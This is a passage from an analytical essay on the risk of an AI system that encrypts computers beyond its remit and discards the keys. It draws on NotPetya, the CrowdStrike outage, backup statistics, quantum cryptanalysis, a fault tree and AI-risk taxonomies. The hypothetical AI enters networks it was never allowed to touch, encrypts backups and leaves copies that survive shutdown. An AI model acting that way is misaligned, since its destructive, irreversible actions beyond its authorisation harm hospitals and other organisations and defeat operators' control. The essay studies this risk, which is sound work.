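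Organisations use the same effect deliberately to get rid of data, whereas the people in the encryption story wanted to keep theirs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts destroying the keys as a way to erase a disk, and its current guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), includes the method under the name cryptographic erase. In a release note, NIST (2025) describes the method as common across all encrypted media and says the new edition adds advice on destroying the keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. The advice about keys managed by others matters because a forgotten copy of the key would undo the erasure. A draft that NIST published in July 2025 defines successful erasure as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort".

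### Which keys the system destroys

In the story so far, the system encrypts stored data with its own keys and then discards the keys. The disks still hold the same number of bits, but the information is destroyed because nobody can turn those bits back into medical records.

"Destroys the private keys" could also mean the keys that websites already use. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. The bank's server uses the matching private key to prove its identity. If a system deleted that key, browsers would refuse to connect and customers could not log in, but the account records would remain readable on the bank's disks.

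The bank can fix this by creating a new key pair and getting a new certificate. Websites already replace their certificates routinely and will soon do so more often. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a company that issues certificates, told Hackread in *Google Sets 2029 Deadline as Quantum Computers Threaten Encryption* that starting in 2029 a certificate will last at most 47 days, which means about eight replacements a year.

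The repair would be much harder if the certificate authorities had lost their own keys. Browsers and devices come with a list of authorities they trust, so their makers would have to send out a new list, and they normally send such updates over the connections that had failed. Some old equipment might never receive it. Even so, the failure would cause a long interruption without destroying data.

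If a hospital had already encrypted its own disks, a system that deleted its private key would do as much harm as one that encrypted the scans itself. To judge whether the loss of a key matters permanently, an assessor has to check whether any stored data depends on it.

### Why nobody could guess the key

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who tries them all will find the right one about halfway through, on average. Suppose a billion computers each test a billion keys a second, which makes 10^18 guesses a second in total. The average search then takes:

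(2^128 / 2) / 10^18 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 5.4 trillion years

The search would take more than 5 trillion years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. With computers a million times faster, it would still take more than 5 million years, and in the hospital's case it would decrypt only one scan.

People who defeat encryption usually exploit a mistake, such as a predictable key or one left in a computer's memory. This gives reason for hope after an accident, because careless engineers may have been careless about the encryption too. But well-tested encryption software is free and easy to use, so a system can encrypt data correctly even if its objective is badly wrong.

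### What a quantum computer would change

Quantum computers use qubits, which follow the rules of quantum physics and allow shortcuts for certain mathematical problems. A large enough machine would threaten RSA but hardly affect AES.

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search N possible symmetric keys in roughly √N steps, or about 2^64 steps for a 128-bit key. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* why such a search is impractical. The steps have to happen one after another, and dividing the search among many machines brings little benefit. Splitting it among 65,536 quantum computers reduces each machine's work by a factor of only 256, compared with 65,536 for the same number of ordinary computers. He calculates that finding one AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running side by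 side for ten years. NIST and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security both still approve 128-bit AES keys.

RSA is different because Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, can factor large numbers efficiently on a quantum computer. Someone with a suitable quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, decrypt the symmetric keys, and open every file. If the encrypting system had used RSA, deleting the private key would not have made the data permanently unrecoverable.

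The estimated size of the machine needed has fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that it would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware.

Two papers from 2026 give lower figures for other kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for 2,048-bit RSA, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel; the 10,000 in the title is a minimum for the algorithm in general. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are circuits that strongly suppress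 bit-flips, one of the two main types of error. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit-flips, which the researchers acknowledge is far beyond anything measured so far. With a bit-flip about every hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits.

Nobody has built such a machine, and forecasts of when someone will vary widely. For their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts, who on average put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. In *Aaronson Warns*, Ivezic (2026) reports that, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, hardware experts now expect one around 2029. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, Google sets 2029 as its target for moving to post-quantum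 cryptography (public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers). Google's date is a precaution, so it is weak evidence of when such a computer will be built.

Google warns of attackers who store encrypted data now so that they can decrypt it later. Victims of the encrypting system could do the same with their own disks. After the NotPetya attack, the security company Positive Technologies recommended in *Everything you wanted to know about NotPetya but were afraid to ask* that victims keep images of their encrypted disks in case researchers found a way to read them.

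How much this would help depends on the number of keys. If the system had used one RSA key pair for every machine, a single run of 3.14 days would recover the private key needed to decrypt all the data. If it had created a separate pair for each of a million machines, one quantum computer of that design would need about 8,600 years to recover them all. A faster design in the same paper, with 611,000 qubits, would take 1.25 hours per key, or about 143 years for a million keys, so the computer's owners would still have to decide whose data to recover first.

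A quantum computer would not help recover the data if the system had used post-quantum encryption, or had discarded the symmetric keys without storing encrypted copies. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, reports that many businesses have not prepared for quantum computers, which suggests that older encryption methods will remain in use for some time. As companies replace these methods, an accident of this kind becomes more likely to lock data permanently.

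### What happened with NotPetya

The NotPetya program encrypted data on a large scale, and nobody had the keys. It spread around the world in June 2017, locking the disks of infected computers and demanding about $300 in Bitcoin. It looked like ransomware, which criminals use to lock data so they can sell victims the means to unlock it.

Criminals who want to be paid need a way to unlock the data. Petya, an earlier program that NotPetya resembled, showed each victim an identification code that contained the disk's key in a form only the attackers could read. According to Computing's *NotPetya is designed to destroy, says Malwarebytes*, the security company Malwarebytes found that NotPetya instead generated this code at random before it had created the key, and erased the key from the disk after encryption. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* also found that the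 code was random, so paying could not get anyone's files back. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* had independently concluded that the ransom demand was a disguise. Kaspersky told Interfax-Ukraine, for *'Handwriting' of NotPetya cyber attack is similar to actions by BlackEnergy group*, that the lost data was probably unrecoverable unless the attackers had made an error in the encryption, and that its researchers had found none.

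The best-documented victim is the Danish shipping company Maersk. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) quotes a passage from WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), which describes how staff found backups of almost all the company's individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of any domain controller. Domain controllers hold a map of the network and control which users can access which systems, so Maersk could not rebuild the rest of its network without one.

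Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another so that any one could take over from the rest. This protects against the failure of a single machine, but NotPetya corrupted nearly all of them. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, the only survivor was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack.

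The Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days. None of the staff there had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes WIRED's account of this journey. *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, in the newsletter Business Knowledge, reports that Maersk later rebuilt roughly 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

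The disruption lasted two weeks, and employees used WhatsApp and Post-it notes to keep goods moving, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Maersk first estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million. By its third-quarter results, it had narrowed the estimate to $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. Boing Boing puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

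Maersk restored its business from copies and lost anything that existed only on an infected machine, including work saved since the last backup. These accounts describe no recovery that came from decrypting a disk.

### An estimate of the permanent loss

Since encrypted data is unlikely to be readable again soon, the permanent loss depends mainly on backups. A simple formula gives its size:

L = R × (1 − B × S)

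L is the share of all organisations that permanently lose their data. R is the share of all organisations that the system reaches, B is the share of reached organisations that have offline backups, and S is the share of restorations that succeed.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 30%, B is 60% and S is 80%. Out of 1,000 organisations, the system reaches 300. Of these, 180 have offline backups, and 144 of those restore their data. The other 156 lose their data permanently, 120 because they had no offline backup and 36 because the restoration failed. L is therefore 15.6%.

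Nobody has measured R for an event like this, and its value depends on how far the system spreads. Surveys of ransomware victims provide a rough substitute for B × S, the share of affected organisations that recover from backups. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers had encrypted data at 1,214 of them. Of those, 66% used backups to recover data, 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and 2% got nothing back.

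Only the backup figure applies to the encryption scenario, because nobody in it has the keys. Using the 2% would understate the permanent loss, at 0.6% of all organisations, because many of those victims recovered their data by paying criminals who had kept the keys.

| Source of the recovery figure | Share that recovers from backups | Permanent loss if the system reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative inputs | 48% | 15.6% |
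| Sophos, all countries, 2026 | 66% | 10.2% |
| Sophos, all countries, 2025 | 54% | 13.8% |
| Sophos, UK, 2026 | 78% | 6.6% |
| Sophos, UK, 2025 | 39% | 18.3% |

The British figures come from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026). It seems unlikely that British organisations became twice as good at restoring backups in a year, so some of that change may be noise.

The 66% is probably too high for this purpose. Since only 2% got nothing back, at least 16% must have both used backups and paid, which suggests that some backups were incomplete. If none of that 16% could have recovered their data without the criminals' keys, the recovery rate falls to 50% and the permanent loss rises to 15%, close to the illustrative figure. However, some organisations that paid may have had good backups and thought paying would be quicker, which would make the 66% too low.

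The survey also covers attacks in ordinary times, when victims can hire specialists and order new equipment. Sophos, which sells security products, puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, not counting any ransom. If the system had reached 30% of all organisations in the same week, they would be competing for the same specialists and equipment. The sample leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, such as many doctors' surgeries, which may have nobody whose job is to check the backups.

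### When backups fail together

The illustrative estimate counts only offline backups, but the Sophos figures do not separate these from backups that stay connected to the network. Many companies prefer connected backups because they update automatically. A system that can break into a company's computers may also be able to reach these backups. In the encryption story, its task gives it a reason to do so, because outsiders might read the backups too.

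Suppose half of the backups behind the 66% recovery rate are online and the system encrypts them along with the originals. Only 33% of the affected organisations then recover their data, and the share of all organisations with permanent loss rises from 10.2% to 20.1%. If all the backups are online and the system encrypts every one, that share rises to the full 30% that were affected.

Having more copies does not solve this if the same program can reach them all over one network, as it could at Maersk. If each of the company's 150 domain controllers had independently had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of losing them all would have been about one in 7 million. In fact, only the one in Ghana survived. It was no better protected than the others, but a power cut had switched it off.

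Shared backup providers create a similar risk, which an average can hide. In the example of 1,000 organisations, all 180 with backups might use the same provider. If that provider has an 80% chance of being able to restore everyone's data and a 20% chance of being able to restore nobody's, the expected number of organisations that lose their data is still 156, but the actual number would be either 120 or all 300.

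An offline backup is safe only until someone connects it. If a hospital connects its only good copy while the system is still active on the network, it could lose that copy too, so someone has to confirm that the system has stopped before restoration begins.

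## Whether the loss would amount to a catastrophe

Losing access to files leads to deaths only when a service that needs them stops and nothing replaces it in time. The severity of the encryption scenario therefore depends on how long each essential service takes to restore and how long people can manage without it.

The amount of data permanently lost is a poor guide to whether the loss would be a catastrophe. A hospital that loses ten years of records can start new ones the same day, and most of its patients will survive. A power company that goes a month without its data could contribute to many more deaths, even if it then recovers all of it. The earlier estimate of how many organisations would never recover their data therefore doesn't measure how many people would be harmed.

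### From locked computers to loss of life

Payments are very vulnerable because the money in a bank account is only a record. If banks cannot read their records, cards stop working and employers cannot pay wages. People could survive this for some time if goods keep arriving. They can use cash, and shops can keep a paper list of what regular customers owe. But cash piles up in supermarket tills, and somebody has to return it to the public through wages or bank branches. A government could also issue ration coupons.

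Losing electricity is more dangerous because most other fallbacks need it. Encryption doesn't damage generators or cables, but grid operators use computers to balance supply and demand. Power companies can run some power stations and substations by hand if they still employ people who know how. Hospitals and waterworks often have diesel generators, but these need fuel deliveries to keep running.

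Deliveries depend on records of what is in each container and where it should go. After NotPetya, Maersk's staff kept goods moving with WhatsApp and Post-it notes, but that worked because WhatsApp and the phone networks were still running. Without them, drivers could still take the same amount of bread to the same shops each morning, but this would fail as needs changed, for instance if people left a city that had no power.

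Hospitals have plans for working without computers. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) describes how hospitals used these "downtime procedures" during a worldwide computer failure. Some were barely affected, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere. Some hospitals were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down.

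Sending patients elsewhere works only if enough other hospitals are open. Suppose a city has ten hospitals of equal size, each able to take 15% more patients than usual. If one closes, the other nine can absorb its patients by each taking 11% more. If two close, the remaining eight would each need to take 25% more, so some patients would go untreated. People who depend on dialysis or insulin would be in danger within days or weeks.

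Shops hold limited stocks, so they could run short of food long before the harvest was affected. Later, farms would run short of fuel, spare parts and fertiliser. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a large-scale infrastructure failure may lead to famine and the collapse of technological civilisation, and cite food research by Cole and colleagues (2016). Denkenberger is affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed people after such an event.

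A loss of industry would reduce harvests but not end them. Suppose a region normally grows 90 tonnes of grain, of which people eat 60 and animals eat 30. Without fuel and fertiliser, the harvest falls by 40%, to 54 tonnes. If the animals still get their 30 tonnes, people are left with 24, or 40% of their usual grain. If people eat the whole harvest, they have 90% of their usual amount, though far less meat and milk. In this example, a famine depends less on the size of the harvest than on whether anyone can divert the animals' grain and transport it to people.

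That takes fuel, lorries and some form of payment, so the services fail and recover together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services, from propagation, in which one service's failure brings down another. The encryption story involves both. The system locks the power and phone companies' computers in the same week, and each company then needs the other to make repairs. Delayed repairs prolong the phone failure, which delays repairs further.

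### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers running Microsoft Windows. Nobody intended harm. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2024). It still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from banks and health services.

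Microsoft attributed the severity to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500. The number of locked machines is therefore a poor measure of severity unless an assessor also knows what the machines do.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, but ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. One likely reason is that factories can make up lost production later, while airlines cannot rebook stranded passengers on full planes. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, health care lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion. Those three sectors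 account for nearly three quarters of the $5.4 billion total.

These figures cover lost revenue and extra expenses, not harm to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes research that regularly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. At least 759 American hospitals had some disruption, and more than a fifth of the observed outages involved services that patients use directly. The method can detect that a service was down but not whether anyone died as a result.

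The CrowdStrike outage came nowhere near causing harm on the scale of civilisation, although Doan and Day (2024) call it a catastrophe in their headline, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. The affected machines still held their data, and CrowdStrike had a fix that staff could install by hand. More than 99% of Windows machines still worked, so a technician could use one to look up the repair instructions.

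If the losses grew in proportion to the number of machines, an outage of every Windows computer would cost the same companies at least $540 billion. This estimate could be too high, because the machines that failed in 2024 did unusually important work. It could also be far too low, because the people who coped in 2024 relied on services that were still running. Passengers on a grounded airline can sometimes switch to another, but not if every airline is grounded.

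### Economic estimates of a worldwide attack

The insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a larger event, a cyberattack on a major payments system used by financial companies. Their headline estimate is that 107 countries would lose $3.5 trillion in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, over five years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the estimates range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the United States would lose the most, at $1.1 trillion, followed by China at $470 billion.

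The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $3.5 trillion is about 13 days' output and $16 trillion about two months'. In a separate scenario, Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers put the cost of a human pandemic at $13.6 trillion, which is between the losses from the milder and the extreme versions of the payments attack.

A pandemic and a payments attack with the same cost would probably not kill the same number of people. Enormous numbers of people would die if the world lost $16 trillion by producing nothing for two months, but if it lost the same amount through slightly slower growth over five years, most people would be worse off but still able to eat. Farming makes up only a few per cent of world output, so the loss of most of the food supply can appear as a modest decline in a model based on GDP.

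The Lloyd's scenario is also narrower than the encryption story, because it involves an attack on only one payments system. The estimates are most useful as evidence that losing a single service for a limited time could cost trillions of dollars without threatening civilisation. They don't show what would happen if power, transport and communications failed in the same week.

### The dispute over severity

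Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus confined to one domain would cause extinction, but they think a global catastrophe is possible if a virus built to do maximum damage reaches almost all computers. Their main reason is that power generation, transport and food production, which used to work without computers, increasingly depend on them, so switching the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medication. They compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell.

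The organism comparison exaggerates the danger, because a village with a well and fields can survive on its own for at least a while, unlike a liver cell. The concern about computerisation is stronger, because a manual fallback exists only while somebody remembers how to use it. A company that gets rid of its last paper forms and lets go of the staff who filled them in has lost its fallback, even if nothing goes wrong for years.

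The encrypting system reaches almost all computers and treats every disk alike, so it might lock the computers of a dam or a nuclear plant, although it is not a weapon designed to do so at the worst moment. Turchin and Denkenberger note that nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams become dangerous without intensive maintenance.

A more relaxed view is that normal mechanisms will deal with this kind of failure. If a single AI system came to manage the electricity grid or the internet because that was efficient, one bug could do great damage. But the danger is easy to foresee, and people already distrust AI and doubt its reliability, so companies and regulators would have good reason to prepare. The CrowdStrike outage gives this view some support, because organisations restored their services without any new institution or emergency law.

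However, the outage also showed that a predictable risk can go uncorrected, since anyone could have known that thousands of important organisations installed the same company's updates. Insurance is one of the normal mechanisms that should encourage preparation, but Parametrix expected it to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the loss. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance were about $9.2 billion in 2022, according to Carrier Management, so the $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's scenario equals about 380 years of premiums at that level. A company also has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Normal mechanisms seem adequate for outages that leave most of the world working, but nobody has tested them on anything larger.

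*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that AI could contribute to a civilisation-scale disaster but argues that anyone predicting extinction must also explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. People live in many places and circumstances, so some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. The paper also distinguishes extinction from the permanent loss of civilisation and from the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent.

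This is a serious obstacle to the most extreme versions of the encryption story. Encryption does not poison the soil or destroy printed books, and hundreds of millions of people already grow much of their own food. Extinction would require something else, such as a nuclear war started in the confusion. Permanent collapse is easier to imagine, but an argument for it would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. A large number of deaths is much more plausible and would be enough for a catastrophe.

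Sceptics doubt that such scenarios deserve much attention. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) divides AI risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs and the concentration of computing power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He argues that the speculative risks draw money and regulation away from the observable ones. He writes that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct.

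The encryption story doesn't require any of these, so most of his argument doesn't apply to it. His evidence also predates the agent incidents of 2026. But his demand for observed evidence is reasonable, and the scenario meets it only in part. The CrowdStrike outage is a documented case of a software mistake stopping essential services around the world, but no AI system has caused anything comparable. He also counts as an observable risk that four companies control 90% of computing power. This makes the scenario worse, because the more organisations depend on the same few companies, the more of them one failure can stop.

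### Combining the steps in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers have long used fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. The outcome is at the top, and each layer below it lists the events or conditions that could produce the layer above. An AND gate means every condition below it must hold, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. An AND gate joins six conditions:

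- Such a superintelligence is possible.
- People build the AI it grows from.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the catastrophe does not happen. The rest of the tree shows different ways some of them could come about. For example, containment fails if the developers never tried to contain the superintelligence or if it escapes.

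A tree for the encryption story needs a condition for recovery, because locked computers cause mass deaths only if people fail to restore or replace essential services in time. It does not need conditions for superintelligence, which the story does not require, or deterrence, which is irrelevant to a program that cannot understand a threat. The table gives an illustrative probability for each condition. The first is a probability per year, and each of the others assumes that the conditions above it have occurred.

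| Condition | Chance if recovery fails separately | Chance if one cause defeats containment and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system starts encrypting computers it should not touch | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| It can get into most kinds of computer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Containment fails, so it locks essential services across most of the world | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recovery fails, so people cannot restore or replace those services before very many die | 0.1 | 0.5 |
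| **All four in the same year** | **3 in 100,000** | **15 in 100,000** |

With an AND gate, the chances multiply, giving 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00003, or about one in 33,000 each year. Over 50 years, that comes to 0.15% if nothing changes.

The 0.3 chance that containment fails could come from an OR gate. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the operators notice too late and a 0.125 chance that copies of the program survive a shutdown. Containment succeeds only if neither happens. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, which leaves a 0.3 chance of failure. The overall chance of failure rises with each added way to fail and falls with each added barrier that must also fail.

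Recovery is less of a barrier if it depends on the same things as containment. Suppose technicians everywhere log in through one company's service to disconnect infected networks and to open their backups. If the encrypting system locks that service, they can do neither. Suppose also that the loss of the service causes four in nine containment failures and makes recovery impossible each time. If recovery fails in 10% of the remaining cases, it fails 50% of the time overall. The final annual probability is then five times as high, at 15 in 100,000 or about one in 6,700, even though the system is no more capable than before.

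A catastrophe would have to cause a permanent loss, such as extinction or permanent collapse, to be counted in the first part of the calculation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. The paper multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it leads to such a loss, then adds a separate term for permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe. It gives no figures, but if one catastrophe in 100 led to a permanent loss, a 3 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would mean a 3 in 10 million chance of permanent loss by this route.

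### Why the result is not a forecast

Nobody has measured any of the four chances, and small errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If each figure in the first column could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the yearly chance could be anywhere from about one in 2.7 million to one in 410. That range could support either the view that the scenario is negligible or the view that it is urgent.

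The historical record cannot narrow that range much. No program has caused a catastrophe of this kind in the 38 years since Morris's program disrupted the early internet in 1988. But even if the chance had been 1% every year, far above anything in that range, there would have been a 68% chance of no catastrophe in those 38 years. For nearly all of that time, no AI system could break into a defended network without help, either.

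The inputs will also change. The second condition depends on how well AI systems can attack unfamiliar machines, and an estimate of that ability from early 2026 was out of date by December. Better defences could lower the figure. A tree also covers only the routes its author thought of, so a catastrophe could happen in a way it leaves out.

Barrett and Baum left numbers out of their tree because many of the inputs were too uncertain, but they thought it could still guide decisions. The encryption tree can do the same. Halving any one of the four chances halves the result, whatever the true figures are, so an organisation can start with the condition cheapest to reduce. In the example with the shared login service, giving the backups a separate way in would cut the result by four fifths.

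## Why the scenario is treated as distinct from deliberate malice

Most of the fault tree would stay the same if somebody had set out to lock the world's computers. The system would still have to get into many kinds of machine, and people would still have to restore power and payments before very many died. The main difference is whether the encryption starts with a badly written task or with a person who wants the damage.

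Harm is malicious if a person or system intends it, but not if they only foresee, risk or fail to notice it, however bad it is. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river to save money knows that fish will die but does not want to kill them. By the same standard, a general agent that locked a hospital's files even though it could predict the hospital's loss would be dangerous but not malicious.

### How the main classifications draw the line

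Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI systems by cause and by stage. The cause can be someone's deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings (such as a cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit), or changes the system makes to itself. Each can take effect before or after release, which gives eight combinations.

The encryption story describes a mistake, but when the mistake happens depends on the version. If engineers built the objective into a specialised program, they made the mistake before release and might have caught it in testing. If a customer typed the instruction into a general agent, the mistake came after release, when the developer had finished testing. Yampolskiy's examples of mistakes after release include a user giving a poorly considered command.

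He calls the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. He considers deliberately malevolent AI, rather than accidents, the most important problem and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants to do harm can build in every other kind of fault on purpose.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish risks by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent them. Preventing misuse requires changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, while preventing an accident requires an engineer to be more patient, competent or cautious. They add a third kind, structural risk, in which changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about as high as before. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what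 set it off.

One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

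The encryption story looks like an accident in this scheme, but it could have a similar history. If the security company's rivals promised to protect a customer's whole network overnight, the company might drop its rule that a person approves each new network, perhaps over the objections of a more careful engineer.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, put a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

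- Is one unified group accountable for it?
- Did that group expect it to have a major impact on society?
- Did the group expect it to pose a substantial risk?
- Did the group intend to harm anyone?
- Was the group acting for a state?

The first question answered "no" determines the type of risk, so every harm to society fits somewhere. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case does not make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would do the same. They criticise Yampolskiy's scheme because it assumes that a system's creators share a single intention.

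The first "no" for the encryption story comes at the second question, because the company expected to affect only its own data, so the story is classed as a "bigger than expected" risk. But this classification depends on who counts as the creators, which is hard to decide. The developer of a general agent expects it to change society, while the customer who wrote the instruction expected to secure some files.

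*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive pressure (the "AI race"), organisational failures, and rogue AIs. The encrypting system would probably fall under rogue AIs, since that category includes systems that take a flawed objective to an extreme. But the paper describes the category as the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than people, and a program that understands only software does not fit that description. The missing boundary and the dismissed alerts fit better under organisational failures, alongside Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

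The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes specialised programs. A general agent's mistake would be a malfunction, but it fits neither of the report's two kinds of malfunction well. One is unreliability, such as fabricated information or flawed code. The other is loss of control, where people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. In the encryption story, the operators might regain control in a minute by switching the system off, but they would not get the data back.

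None of these schemes puts the encryption story under malice. They differ more over cases where somebody knew of the danger and went ahead.

### What changes when nobody means harm

Attackers usually have something to lose, such as their money or freedom, so a credible threat of punishment can prevent some attacks. Threats can help prevent accidents only by influencing the people who build and run the program, and they work less directly. Engineers who forget to set a boundary don't know they are doing anything wrong, so the prospect of a penalty mainly gives them a reason to look harder for mistakes.

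After the accident, victims also cannot pay a ransom for the keys, and police cannot recover them by making an arrest, because nobody has them. Victims of the NotPetya attack could not buy their keys either, so responders cannot tell from a missing key whether they are dealing with a mistake or an attack.

The warning signs also differ. Investigators can often find attackers through threats, payments or contact with known criminals. An honest security company leaves no such trail, and the evidence of danger is instead in its system's task description, which sets no limit on whose computers the system may enter, and in the test results, which come from a network of ten machines. The company has little reason to hide either document from an auditor, but nobody outside has much reason to ask for them because the company doesn't look like a threat.

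When there is no attacker, responsibility falls on the people who designed, sold, configured and operated the system. They may work for different companies, like Anthropic and its test supplier in 2026, and each company may reasonably believe another is in charge of the boundary.

### One outcome with four causes

"Accident" can describe both harm that an engineer could not have foreseen and harm that followed a warning a manager ignored. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much, perhaps most, of the risk comes from negligent but unintended events, which the reader places between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that calling a product failure an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is right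 about how people use the word, but a single category still hides the difference between unforeseeable and negligent harm, which matters to courts and to prevention.

Suppose the same 10,000 organisations lose the same data, and nobody has the keys. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- An unforeseen error: the engineers tested the system on a small network and never considered what it would do on one without a boundary.
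- A known risk taken for profit: during a rehearsal, the system entered a supplier's network. An engineer reported this, but a manager released the system anyway to meet a contract deadline.
- A runaway weapon: a military unit told the system to lock the computers of an enemy's railway, and it spread through shared suppliers to the rest of the world.
- An intended attack: a group told the system to lock every computer it could reach.

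The table gives a reasonable placement of each case in the five classifications.

| Cause | Yampolskiy | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen error | Mistake | Accident | Bigger than expected | Organisational failure or rogue AI | Malfunction |
| Known risk taken for profit | Mistake | Accident with structural causes | Wilful indifference | AI race or organisational failure | Malfunction |
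| Runaway weapon | On purpose | Misuse, perhaps with structural causes | State weaponisation | AI race or malicious use | Malicious use |
| Intended attack | On purpose | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation | Malicious use | Malicious use |

Only Critch and Russell have a separate category for managers who ignore warnings. In their example, a technology company's automated testing system learns to gain users by creating problems that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.

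A runaway weapon is harder to classify because someone intended harm, but not the harm that occurred. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers only events that kill nearly everyone, and counts such an event as intentional if it began with an intent to kill anyone. It compares this to transferred intent, the legal doctrine under which someone who tries to kill one person and kills another instead is still a murderer.

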